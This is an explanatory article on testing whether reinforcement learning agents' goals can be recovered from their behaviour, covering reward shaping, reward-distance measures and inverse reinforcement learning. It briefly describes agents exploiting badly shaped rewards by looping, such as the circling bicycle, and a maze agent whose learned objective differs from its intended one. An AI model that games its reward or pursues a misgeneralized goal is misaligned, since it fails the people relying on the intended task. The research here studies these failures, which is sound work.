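# Training agents on different reward functions in one environment to test whether their goals can be recovered from behaviour

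## What is the test, and what would it mean to recover a goal?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in a setting such as a video game. A rule called the reward function gives each step a numerical score, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total score. In a goal identification test, an experimenter trains several agents in the same setting, each on a different reward function. An observer, either a person or another program, sees how the agents act and must match each agent to its reward function. The experimenter wrote the reward functions and so can check the observer's answers.

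Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran such a test with the Atari game Ms. Pacman. (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning, the study of how to make trained agents understandable to people.) Pacman moves through a maze full of dots while ghosts chase her. A few energy pills temporarily turn the ghosts blue, which lets Pacman eat them. They trained four agents for ten million steps each, using the same learning algorithm and the same kind of neural network. One agent earned 1 point for every dot. Another earned 1 point for each energy pill and each blue ghost, and nothing for dots. A third earned half a point for every timestep it stayed alive, while the fourth lost half a point per timestep, so its best strategy was to get caught quickly.

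Most people would learn nothing from looking inside the four finished programs. Each is a network of the same shape with different numbers in it, and none of the numbers is labelled "dots". To see a difference, they would have to watch the programs play.

### Environments, rewards and policies

"Environment" here means everything about the task except the score: the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state. For Pacman, a state records where Pacman and the ghosts are and which dots remain, and the actions are moving in one of four directions or doing nothing. This is called a Markov decision process without reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning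 Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, write it as M = (S, A, H, P), where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, H the number of steps in an episode and P the transition probabilities. They write M ∪ r for the complete problem, with a reward function r added. In the test, M stays the same and only r changes from agent to agent.

A reward function scores single steps. Training aims at the total, called the return, and usually gives less weight to rewards that come later. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the return for a task with no fixed end as a discounted sum:

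G = r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …

Here r_1 is the next reward, r_2 the one after it, and γ, the discount rate, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a dot Pacman eats right away counts 1, and one it eats ten steps later counts about 0.35. With γ near 0, only the next few steps matter, so two agents with the same reward function but different discount rates may play quite differently.

Of the two Pacman agents that score by the timestep, one gains half a point per step and the other loses half a point. If γ = 0.99 and the episode ends when Pacman dies, the first agent's return is about 4.8 for a life of 10 steps and about 31.7 for a life of 100 steps, so a longer life is better. The second agent's returns for the same two lives are about −4.8 and −31.7, so a shorter life is better.

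A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives the probability of each action in each state. At a junction, for example, the agent might go left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Because chance affects the return, reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected return, which is the average over many plays. The agent plays and receives rewards, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Towers and colleagues used an algorithm called a deep Q-network, in which a neural network learns to estimate the return that will follow each action.

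Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that once training stops, an agent's actions no longer depend on the objective that training used to select it. Someone observing the trained agent therefore sees only the effects that the rewards had on it during training.

Different reward functions can also express the same goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare a reward function to a sentence, and the preferences it expresses to the sentence's meaning. Two different sentences can have the same meaning. Similarly, doubling every number in a reward function leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the goal stays the same. It would therefore be unreasonable to ask an observer for the exact numbers. But adding 1 to each step's reward can reverse the goal, because it turns the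 reward function of the Pacman that loses half a point per step into that of the Pacman that gains half a point per step.

### The test stated formally

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe the general form of the test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The experimenter fixes an environment and writes N non-overlapping reward functions, R_1, R_2, …, R_N. Training an agent on each one produces N policies, π_1, π_2, …, π_N. The experimenter then picks one policy π_i without revealing which, shows the observer a state of the environment and an explanation of the agent's decision there, and asks the observer to choose the agent's goal from a list of plain-language descriptions. The score is the share of correct answers. With one description for each reward function, random guessing would score 1/N on average, or 25% for the four Pacman agents.

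"Non-overlapping" is ambiguous in this definition. It could mean that the functions reward different events, such as those involving dots and those involving ghosts. It could also mean that good play under one function looks different from good play under another, and Towers and colleagues asked for something like this when they looked for goals that lead to observably different behaviour. Only this second kind of difference helps an observer infer the goal. Functions that reward different events can still produce similar play. For example, an agent that earns points for dots and an agent that earns points for staying alive both have reason to avoid ghosts. Conversely, "survive" and "lose a life" score the same event with opposite signs, yet they should be the easiest pair in the set to tell apart.

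An answer key makes it possible to check whether a proposed reward function is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) gives the example of ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned by imitating human drivers, whose aims are hard to write down as a reward function. Someone could watch those drivers and propose a reward function that sounds right, but there would be nothing to check it against. Towers and colleagues see a similar gap in research on explanations, because game-playing agents don't come with correct answers the way systems trained on labelled examples do. Researchers who train the agents themselves avoid this problem because they know which reward function they used.

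Gyevnar and Towers had similar reasons for using the test. They wanted to know whether explanations help people find an agent's faults, and they objected that researchers too often only ask people whether they feel they understand. A question with a right answer measures whether the explanation helped, rather than people's opinion of their own understanding.

The more common question is what the agent will do next. Its answer can also be checked, by running the policy, and the question works in almost any environment. But the next action can be easy to guess, and an agent may take hundreds or thousands of actions on the way to its goal, so predicting one correctly is weak evidence of understanding the whole sequence. A Pacman halfway down a corridor with a ghost behind it will probably go forward whether its rewards came from dots or from survival. Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their comparison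 with a small grid world in which a soldier's goal may be to protect a villager, to only kill skeletons, or to die as soon as possible. In their example, the soldier next moves north to deal with a skeleton that threatens the villager. A soldier rewarded only for kills might well take the same step. Towers and colleagues add that training aims to maximise the sum of rewards over the episode and doesn't directly target the next action.

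Gyevnar and Towers also consider asking for the agent's next sub-goal, such as getting over the nearest bridge, which covers a more useful stretch of time than a single move. But there is no agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers might have to label the states by hand. Another option is to ask what change to the situation would make the agent act differently, such as moving the villager three tiles closer to the soldier. Researchers could check an answer by running the policy on the altered state, though finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computation. By comparison, identifying the overall goal is easy to score and still works when details of the environment vary, but researchers must first write several reward functions, describe each one and train an agent on it.

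### Three things that "the agent's goal" can mean

Even if the observer picks the right description, it is not obvious what they have recovered, because people use "the agent's goal" for at least three different things. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish them using the example of an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The designer's intended goal is for the agent to find its way out. The training reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In every training maze, the doors happen to be red.

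In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the trained agent may go to a blue door, or it may just as reliably go to something red. If it goes for red, the goal that best explains its behaviour is "reach something red". This is its behavioural objective, which is roughly what a perfect observer would infer from everything the agent does, including in situations that training never covered. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies agents that fail in this way, keeping their skills in unfamiliar surroundings but heading for the wrong place.

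The answer key in a goal identification test records the training reward, but the observer sees behaviour, which is evidence about the behavioural objective. If the list of possible answers contains phrases like "survive", it also brings in the intended goal, because these phrases describe what the designer wanted the reward function to produce. Marking an answer right or wrong therefore assumes that the training reward, the behavioural objective and the intended goal agree. This assumption may be safe for simple games and familiar mazes, but the design does not guarantee it.

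Experimenters can't always read the correct answer to such a test off the reward function. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pacman agent that earned 1 for an ordinary pill (a dot), 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a blue ghost. The agent concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze holds so many more of them. The experimenters wanted people to identify the agents' priorities, so before the study they determined the correct answers by watching each agent play several full games and looking at its estimates of future return. The agent may have been doing exactly what its rewards made worthwhile, but its reward function and its priorities were still different things. An experimenter therefore has to decide which of the two people should identify.

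Having a behavioural objective can also be trivial. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. That objective fits the cap's behaviour perfectly but is useless.

### With a list and without one

Choosing a reward function from a list is much easier than writing one down from nothing, partly because the list supplies ideas. A Pacman that runs straight at the ghosts matches only one of the four descriptions, so an observer can pick "lose a life" even if they would never have thought of it unprompted. A well-founded choice of R_i means only that the behaviour fits R_i better than it fits the other candidates. Any number of reward functions off the list might fit equally well.

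Without a list of candidate reward functions, the task becomes inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A useless answer can then be technically correct. Zhao and colleagues give the standard example, a reward function that is zero everywhere. Every policy is optimal under it, so it is consistent with any behaviour. A list of sensible candidates excludes that answer.

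Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, built a version with no list. They give a language model recordings of an expert at some task and recordings of random behaviour, and the model writes a reward function in Python. A search procedure has the model revise the code repeatedly and keeps the versions that best separate the expert's states from the others. They then train a fresh agent on the winning code and add its behaviour to the negative examples, which exposes mistakes in the code for the next round. They judge the result by how well agents trained on the code do at the original task. On a simulated walking robot called Ant, such agents averaged 6,085 points with one of the language models, against 6,239 for agents trained on the true reward. This is good evidence that agents can learn the task from the code, but weaker evidence that the code matches the original reward function,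 since agents can learn the same task from quite different functions.

### What can differ between versions of the test

The amount of evidence the observer gets can vary widely. Towers and colleagues gave people a single game screen and one explanation, which might be a heat map of what influenced the next move or a clip of the agent in a similar position during training. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), Huber, Demmler and colleagues showed people five screens with the action the agent chose in each. An algorithm picked screens where the choice of action mattered. A program acting as observer could have thousands of complete games, or the policy itself.

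The candidate goals also vary. Huber and colleagues had three Pacman agents: one trained on the game's normal score, in which blue ghosts are worth the most, one that earned points only for power pills, and one that earned a point for every step on which no ghost killed it. Participants saw a list of six kinds of object in the game and chose up to two that mattered most to the agent's strategy, rather than choosing among the three goals. Septon and colleagues used overlapping reward functions in a simulated driving experiment that came before their Pacman one. Three of their four drivers earned points for the same three things in different amounts. The "Fast and Furious" driver got 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane, while the "Good Citizen" got 1, 3 and 8. Telling these two apart means recovering an order of priorities, which is a finer distinction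 than whether a Pacman chases ghosts or runs from them.

The score expected from random guessing depends on the scoring rule. In the object-picking task, a participant earned the point only by choosing the right object and no wrong one. Also choosing Pacman was not penalized, because every agent relies on Pacman's position. There are 21 ways to pick one or two objects out of six, and only 2 of them earn the point, so random guessing among the 21 would succeed about 10% of the time, compared with 25% in the four-goal test. Zhao and colleagues report that when there is no list to choose from, the field has not agreed on how to measure the distance between the reward functions a method recovers and the true ones.

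With human observers, the chance rate may be the wrong baseline. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, to check whether people's unaided answers are close to random or favour particular answers. Someone who knows Pacman well may beat 25% from the game screen alone, and someone who can't believe that an agent would try to die will never pick "lose a life", even when it is the right answer.

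## When do different reward functions produce different behaviour?

Agents with different reward functions sometimes act exactly alike, and an observer can then only guess which reward function each one was trained on. In a toy example, we can work out by hand when this happens.

A corridor has an apple at one end and a pear at the other, six steps apart. An agent starts somewhere between them and moves one cell at a time, and the episode ends when it reaches either fruit. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a fruit n steps away is worth its reward times 0.9^(n−1). Agent A gets a reward of 1 for the apple and 0 for the pear, so its best policy is to walk to the apple wherever it starts.

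### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward in A's reward function by the same positive number does not change the best policy, as with the doubling described earlier.

Adding a constant c to the reward for every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length or never end. Over T steps it adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the return, and this amount is the same for every policy if T is the same. But in the corridor, the length of an episode depends on how the agent moves. If we add 0.2 to the reward for every step, an agent that starts midway and walks to the apple gets about 1.35, while one that paces up and down forever gets 2, so the best policy is to avoid fruit.

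The third change is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that a designer can give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here a is the action and s′ the state it leads to. Designers use this "potential shaping" to speed up learning, for example by giving a higher potential to states nearer the goal. It leaves the best policy alone because the added terms cancel along any path. Over three steps they come to

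[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so after T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes two cases in which the first term disappears. If the episode never ends, the term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends, the designer can remove the term by giving every end state a potential of zero. Both cases leave −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started.

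In the corridor, let Φ be minus the number of steps to the apple, and zero once the episode is over. An agent that starts two steps from the apple and walks to it gets shaping rewards of 1.1 and 1, which come to 2 after discounting. If it walks to the pear instead, it gets −0.7, −0.6, −0.5 and 5, which also come to 2 after discounting. So A's best policy is still to take the apple, even though its new reward function gives 5 for the last step onto the pear and 2 for the last step onto the apple. Someone who looked at the individual rewards without adding them up would probably think A was seeking the pear.

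The potential must be zero at the end of the episode. If the pear kept a potential of −6, the shaping on the walk to it would total about −1.9 instead of 2, penalising the agent for eating pears. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns of this problem in training that cuts experience into finite episodes, because the leftover potential term then depends on where each episode stops.

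A bonus that does not cancel out can change the goal completely. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gets 100 for reaching its destination. If a designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the bicycle gains a net point by stepping forward and then back, and it can repeat this forever. Under potential shaping, the step back would lose another 3 points, so the loop would lose 2 points overall, as it did before the bonus. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle got rewards for heading towards the goal and no penalty for heading away, and rode in circles around its starting point.

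Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged unless the designer knows more about the environment or its rewards. But a goal identification test uses one particular environment, where reward functions with quite different meanings can share a best policy.

### Where the agent starts

The corridor now has two more agents. Agent B earns 1 for the pear and nothing for the apple. Agent C earns 1 for the apple and 1.2 for the pear. The table gives each agent's best choice from every start.

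| Steps to apple | Apple's value to C | Pear's value to C | A takes | B takes | C takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.787 | apple | pear | apple |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.875 | apple | pear | apple |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.972 | apple | pear | pear |
| 4 | 0.729 | 1.08 | apple | pear | pear |
| 5 | 0.656 | 1.2 | apple | pear | pear |

Starting two steps from the apple, C compares 0.9 with 0.875 and takes the apple, as A does. Starting midway, it compares 0.81 with 0.972 and takes the pear, as B does. An observer who only saw starts next to the apple could not tell A from C, however many they watched. No single start separates all three agents, but two starts can, such as one next to the apple and one midway. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) states more generally that if two reward functions have the same optimal policy, an observer cannot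 tell them apart by watching that policy.

The discount rate also affects whether different reward functions produce different behaviour. With γ = 0.99, a distant fruit loses very little value. Even when C is one step from the apple, the apple is worth 1 to it and the pear about 1.15, so it walks to the pear. C therefore takes the pear from every start and behaves just like B, though neither reward function has changed. A corridor with no pear would distinguish them if the agents had encountered such corridors in training, because C would walk to the apple while B would have no reason to go anywhere.

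### Choosing the reward functions and the test states

An experimenter can check whether the agents' strategies differ by scoring every trained agent under every reward function. If the agent trained to survive eats nearly as many dots as the agent trained to eat dots, the pair is a poor test of whether goals can be recovered from behaviour.

The supply of each kind of reward matters as much as its size. Suppose an agent earns 1 per dot and 5 per energy pill, and comes to a junction with ten dots in a row on one side and a single pill on the other. With γ = 0.9, the dots are worth about 6.5 and the pill at most 5, so the agent goes for the dots. This is how the Pacman agent that Septon and colleagues trained came to concentrate on dots. Conversely, an agent may never learn to look for a kind of reward that rarely turns up during training. When setting the weights, it makes sense to work out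 how much return each source can supply from typical states, and not just compare the numbers in the reward function.

Whether two reward functions produce different behaviour can also depend on the rules of the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a grid of nine cells. If every move works as intended, both have the same best route, along the middle row. If the agent sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff is to walk along the top row, accepting a penalty of 1 to stay clear of a drop with a penalty of 4. Experimenters could make the two agents easier to tell apart by training both in a grid where they sometimes slip.

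After training, the experimenter has to choose which boards to show the agents on. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) trained six agents in one gridworld, with different reward weights for three colours of ball, lava and the step penalty. People corrected an agent's moves and then judged whether its replacement was better. Some watched the old and new agents on a board drawn at random from a pool of 18, while others watched them on a board where their scores differed most. The second group was significantly better at telling whether the change had helped.

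The gap in scores was a sensible way to pick boards for that question, but it could miss many differences in behaviour that would help identify goals. Solomon and colleagues scored a blue ball at 4, a green one at 2 and a red one at −2, so an agent that picks up blue and red gets the same 2 points, before step costs, as an agent that picks up only green. The score gap is zero, even though any observer could see the difference. For identifying goals, it would be better to look for states where the agents' actions or destinations differ.

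Picking the most revealing states inflates the score. Suppose an ideal observer has to decide between A and C, each equally likely, after watching one episode. The observer is always right if the episode starts three to five steps from the apple, but only half the time if it starts one or two steps away. If all five starts are equally likely, the observer is right 80% of the time. All three results are valid, but only the last measures how well the observer would do on ordinary episodes, so the experimenter should report how the states were chosen.

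### How far apart are two reward functions?

With a long list of possible reward functions, it would be useful to know before any training which pairs are too similar. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other doesn't work, because R and 10R can be far apart and still express the same goal. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores scaling, constants and potential shaping:

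D_EPIC(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ(C(R₁), C(R₂))) / 2)

C puts a reward function into a standard form. It adjusts the reward for each step using the average rewards for leaving the step's start and end states, which cancels any potential shaping. ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two standardised functions over a chosen set of steps. The distance is 0 for equivalent functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, even though they have the same best route when the floor isn't slippery.

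The choice of steps can make the measured distance between two reward functions misleading. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function called Mirage, which matched the true one except at a distant spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. The distance was 0.017 when measured on steps from random wandering, which rarely reached that spot. Mixing in steps from an expert, which helped the data cover the area past a wall, raised it to 0.397. Agents trained on Mirage did very badly by the true reward function, despite the small distance measured on random steps.

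EPIC also leaves out how the environment works, and so it can count rewards for steps that no agent could ever take. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment into account. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances, and a simple member is

d(R₁, R₂) = ‖ c(R₁)/‖c(R₁)‖ − c(R₂)/‖c(R₂)‖ ‖

Here ‖·‖ measures the overall size of a reward function, so dividing by it removes differences of scale. The function c removes potential shaping and differences in how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, which don't matter either. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both has the same average as a reward of 2 in one and 0 in the other. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Since a goal identification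 test keeps the environment fixed, STARC seems the better fit.

A small STARC distance between two reward functions limits regret, which is the return an agent loses under one reward function by optimising the other. But agents with similar reward functions can still behave differently. If C starts two steps from the apple and its reward for the pear rises from 1.2 to 1.24, the pear becomes worth 0.904 and the apple is still worth 0.9. This small change makes C walk in the opposite direction, towards the pear, though it loses only about 0.025 by the old reward function.

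A large distance between two reward functions does not guarantee that agents trained on them will behave differently. Skalse and colleagues proved that, in the given environment, a large distance means the two functions rank some pair of policies differently, and that this can cause a sizeable loss. But the trained agents may not follow either policy. Starting two steps from the apple, A and C both take it, although C's reward function ranks walking to the pear above pacing about and A's treats them as equally worthless. Gleave and colleagues give a more extreme case, an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does. All policies get the same return there, so a distance that ignores the environment cannot guarantee a difference in results.

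The distances work as a rough guide. Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and the regret of optimal policies was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot-arm task too large for exact calculation, they estimated a distance of about 0.9 between two equivalent reward functions, whose true distance is 0, and 1.7 between a reward function and its exact opposite. In a large environment, an experimenter can use estimates like these to rank pairs of reward functions, but shouldn't read much into a single value.

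### How far apart are two policies?

Once the agents exist, it is more direct to compare what they do. Skalse and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, η(s,a,s′), the expected number of times the agent makes each possible step, with a step at time t counting γ^t. From this one can build a simple distance between policies:

D(π₁, π₂) = ((1 − γ)/2) · Σ |η₁(s,a,s′) − η₂(s,a,s′)|

The sum runs over all possible steps. The result is 0 if the two agents behave identically from the chosen starts and 1 if they share no steps. For A and C, it is 0 when every episode starts next to the apple and greater than 0 when some start midway.

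A large distance by this measure means that an observer who sees enough of the play can tell the two agents apart. But the difference may have nothing to do with their goals. If two equally short routes lead round a wall, two agents with the same reward function may settle on different ones and end up far apart. The experimenter therefore has to compare the distance between agents with different goals with the usual distance between agents with the same goal.

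### Differences that come from training

Changing only the random seed, the number that determines a network's initial values and the random choices made during training, can produce a very different agent. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid to find the one gap in a wall and reach a goal. In one condition, the agents could see only a five-by-five area and received potential shaping based on the shortest path to the goal. Of ten runs that differed only in their seed, seven learned the task and three never did, with the agents going round in loops until time ran out. The shaping should have left the best policy essentially unchanged, but all ten runs without it learned the task.

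The cause of the failed runs remains unknown. Khabibullaev and Dandekar had a plausible explanation, which was that in those runs an episode that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. But when they shifted the potential so that standing still gave a small negative reward instead of a small positive one, two runs out of ten still failed.

In another condition, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave agents a bonus for every move closer to the goal but no penalty for moves away, the same mistake as with the bicycle. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and they too looped in almost every episode. Looping was a good way to earn reward, since moving back and forth between two cells was worth about as much as reaching the goal. An observer would have had trouble telling these agents from the earlier three, which looped because their training failed.

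Stopping training early causes similar confusion. On a version of the grid with lava, agents with a seven-by-seven view and shaping based on straight-line distance died in the lava in 53% of episodes during the first 500,000 steps, compared with 22.5% without shaping. This happens because end states have zero potential. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava gives an immediate bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward gives about 0.12. The last step onto the pear in the corridor similarly gave a bonus of 5. The lava bonus cancels over a whole episode, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. Someone who saw the agent only at this stage might reasonably conclude that its goal was to die.

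Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for simple learners, adding potential shaping to the reward produces the same updates as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of future return. Changing the reward function in this way is therefore equivalent to changing those initial estimates, and enough training makes up for the difference. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this holds for neural networks in general.

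As a control, experimenters can train several agents on each reward function, with different seeds. If each goal has only one agent, as with the four Pacman agents, the agent's accidental habits can't be separated from the effects of its goal. A program that learns from labelled recordings could then score perfectly by recognising individual agents, so experimenters should train it on some seeds and test it on others. Such habits are more likely to mislead than help people who choose from descriptions. In both cases, experimenters can compare the distance between agents with different goals to the distance between agents with the same goal. If the two are similar, the differences in behaviour may not reflect the goals.

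Training several agents per goal, each with a different seed, also makes failures easier to spot. If three runs in ten fail, as in the maze, a design with one agent per goal has a 30% chance of treating a failed agent as an example of that goal. With three agents per goal, the chance that all three fail is under 3%, though the chance that at least one fails is about 66%. The experimenter can set a minimum return in advance and exclude agents that fall below it, and should report how many were excluded.

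As a further check, an experiment could include two groups of agents whose reward functions differ only by scaling or correct potential shaping. Both groups have the same goal, so an observer who can reliably tell them apart must be detecting some other effect of training.

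## How much of a reward function does behaviour reveal?

Suppose an observer without a list of candidate reward functions watches agent A walk to the apple from every cell of the corridor. The observer knows that γ is 0.9 and that only the two fruits carry rewards, x for the apple and y for the pear. Since A walks to the apple, x can't be negative. Since A walks five steps to the apple even when the pear is one step away, y can't be more than 0.9⁴x, or about 0.66x. The observer can't conclude anything else about the rewards, so y could be negative, zero (its actual value) or more than half of x.

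Agent C's behaviour reveals more about its reward function than agent A's does, because A never takes the pear, while C's choices show how it trades one fruit against the other. C takes the apple when it starts two steps from it but takes the pear when it starts midway, so y must lie between x and about 1.23x, and the true value is 1.2x.

### The problem as Ng and Russell posed it

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the general problem of finding which reward functions an agent could be maximising, given an environment and a policy that is optimal in it. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for training an artificial agent. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch,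 2021) traces related questions back to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover a cost function from the optimal way of controlling a system.

Ng and Russell found the exact condition that a reward function must meet. In the version that Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate, a policy π is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

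(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R is a column of rewards, one for each state. P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions that the policy chooses. I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected return from each state if the agent follows its policy. Multiplying this by P_π − P_a gives the difference in expected return between the states that the policy's action leads to and the states that a leads to. The condition therefore means that the agent can't gain by taking another action once and then returning to its policy, and it follows that no combination of such departures helps either.

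If R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero for any policy and environment, so the zero reward is always a solution. Any constant reward also works if episodes never end, because each row of P_π and P_a adds up to 1 and the constant cancels. Cao and colleagues mention another useless solution, which gives a positive reward for whatever action the agent takes in each state and zero for all others.

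Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, usually with a penalty for large rewards. This excludes the zero reward, but it can still select the wrong function. If A can only step left or right and the penalty is small, the method gives the pear the most negative reward the experimenter's limits allow, because that widens the margin at the cell next to it, even though A's actual reward function doesn't penalise pears.

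Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity, of which only the second matters. The first, representational unidentifiability, covers reward functions that differ only in scale or by an added constant. It also includes the zero reward, because an agent with no preferences may act in any way, including exactly like an agent that has some. A method that always recognised the zero reward would therefore have to get other agents wrong. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions would produce different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one observed.

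### Agents that don't always choose the best action

An optimal agent's behaviour shows which action is best, but not how much better it is than the others. A Boltzmann-rational agent instead chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it can expect after that action and β is a rationality parameter. Suppose β = 10, an apple is worth 1, and the agent is one step from a pear. If the agent expects to play perfectly afterwards, it turns towards the apple 99.9% of the time when the pear is worth nothing, but only 64% of the time when the pear is worth 0.6. Optimal agents with these two reward functions would act identically, so here the Boltzmann-rational agent's mistakes help distinguish the two functions.

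Cao and colleagues worked out how much of the reward such behaviour fixes. Their agents earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied. In each state the bonus is λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how unpredictable the next action is. The best policy under this arrangement is

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − v(s))/λ), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the highest expected return from state s, including bonuses, and E[v(s′)] is the average of v over the possible next states. The agent's choices are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1/λ. The action probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so v(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where the sum is over actions.

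Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

An observer who watches for long enough can estimate π and the transition probabilities. If they also know λ and γ, only v is missing. Although v has to be the value that r itself produces, it can still be any set of numbers. Suppose we choose v arbitrarily and use the formula to define r. Then Q(s,a) is λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s), so v satisfies the equation for the value. That equation has only one solution, so v is the value that r produces. If there were two solutions, then at the state where they differ most, the gap could be at most γ times the largest gap among the next states, which is impossible unless the gap is zero.

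Every choice of v therefore gives a reward function that produces exactly the observed policy, and no other reward functions do. Cao and colleagues confirm this by counting. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives only k − 1 independent numbers per state, since its probabilities add up to 1, so n unknowns remain, one for each state. With 100 states and five actions, an observer who knew the policy perfectly would have 400 independent numbers from which to work out 500 rewards.

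The free numbers are easy to interpret at a single junction. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. Left must then be worth log 9, or about 2.2, more than right. Going left might give 2.2 more reward immediately. Or both moves could give the same immediate reward, with left leading to a state worth about 2.4 more if γ is 0.9. The behaviour determines the total difference, but not how much of it comes from immediate reward and how much from future reward.

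Setting v to zero gives r = λ log π, which rewards the agent for doing what it already tends to do. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this reward function to represent the whole set. It is convenient for calculation but doesn't reveal the agent's goal. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum entropy IRL, a popular family of methods, in effect treats v as constant and so assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead.

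Later work has extended the result without removing the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the freedom in v as potential shaping and notes that it remains however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, the reward can also take any value at steps the agent has no chance of taking. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a version of Cao and colleagues' formula and narrows the set of possible rewards by making assumptions, such as that the reward is zero in most places. That assumption would suit a reward function like "1 for each energy pill", but the narrowing comes from the assumption, not the behaviour.

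### What a second environment adds

Now suppose that two agents have the same reward function but different discount factors, or live in environments with different rules. The formula holds for each of them, and r is the same, so

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

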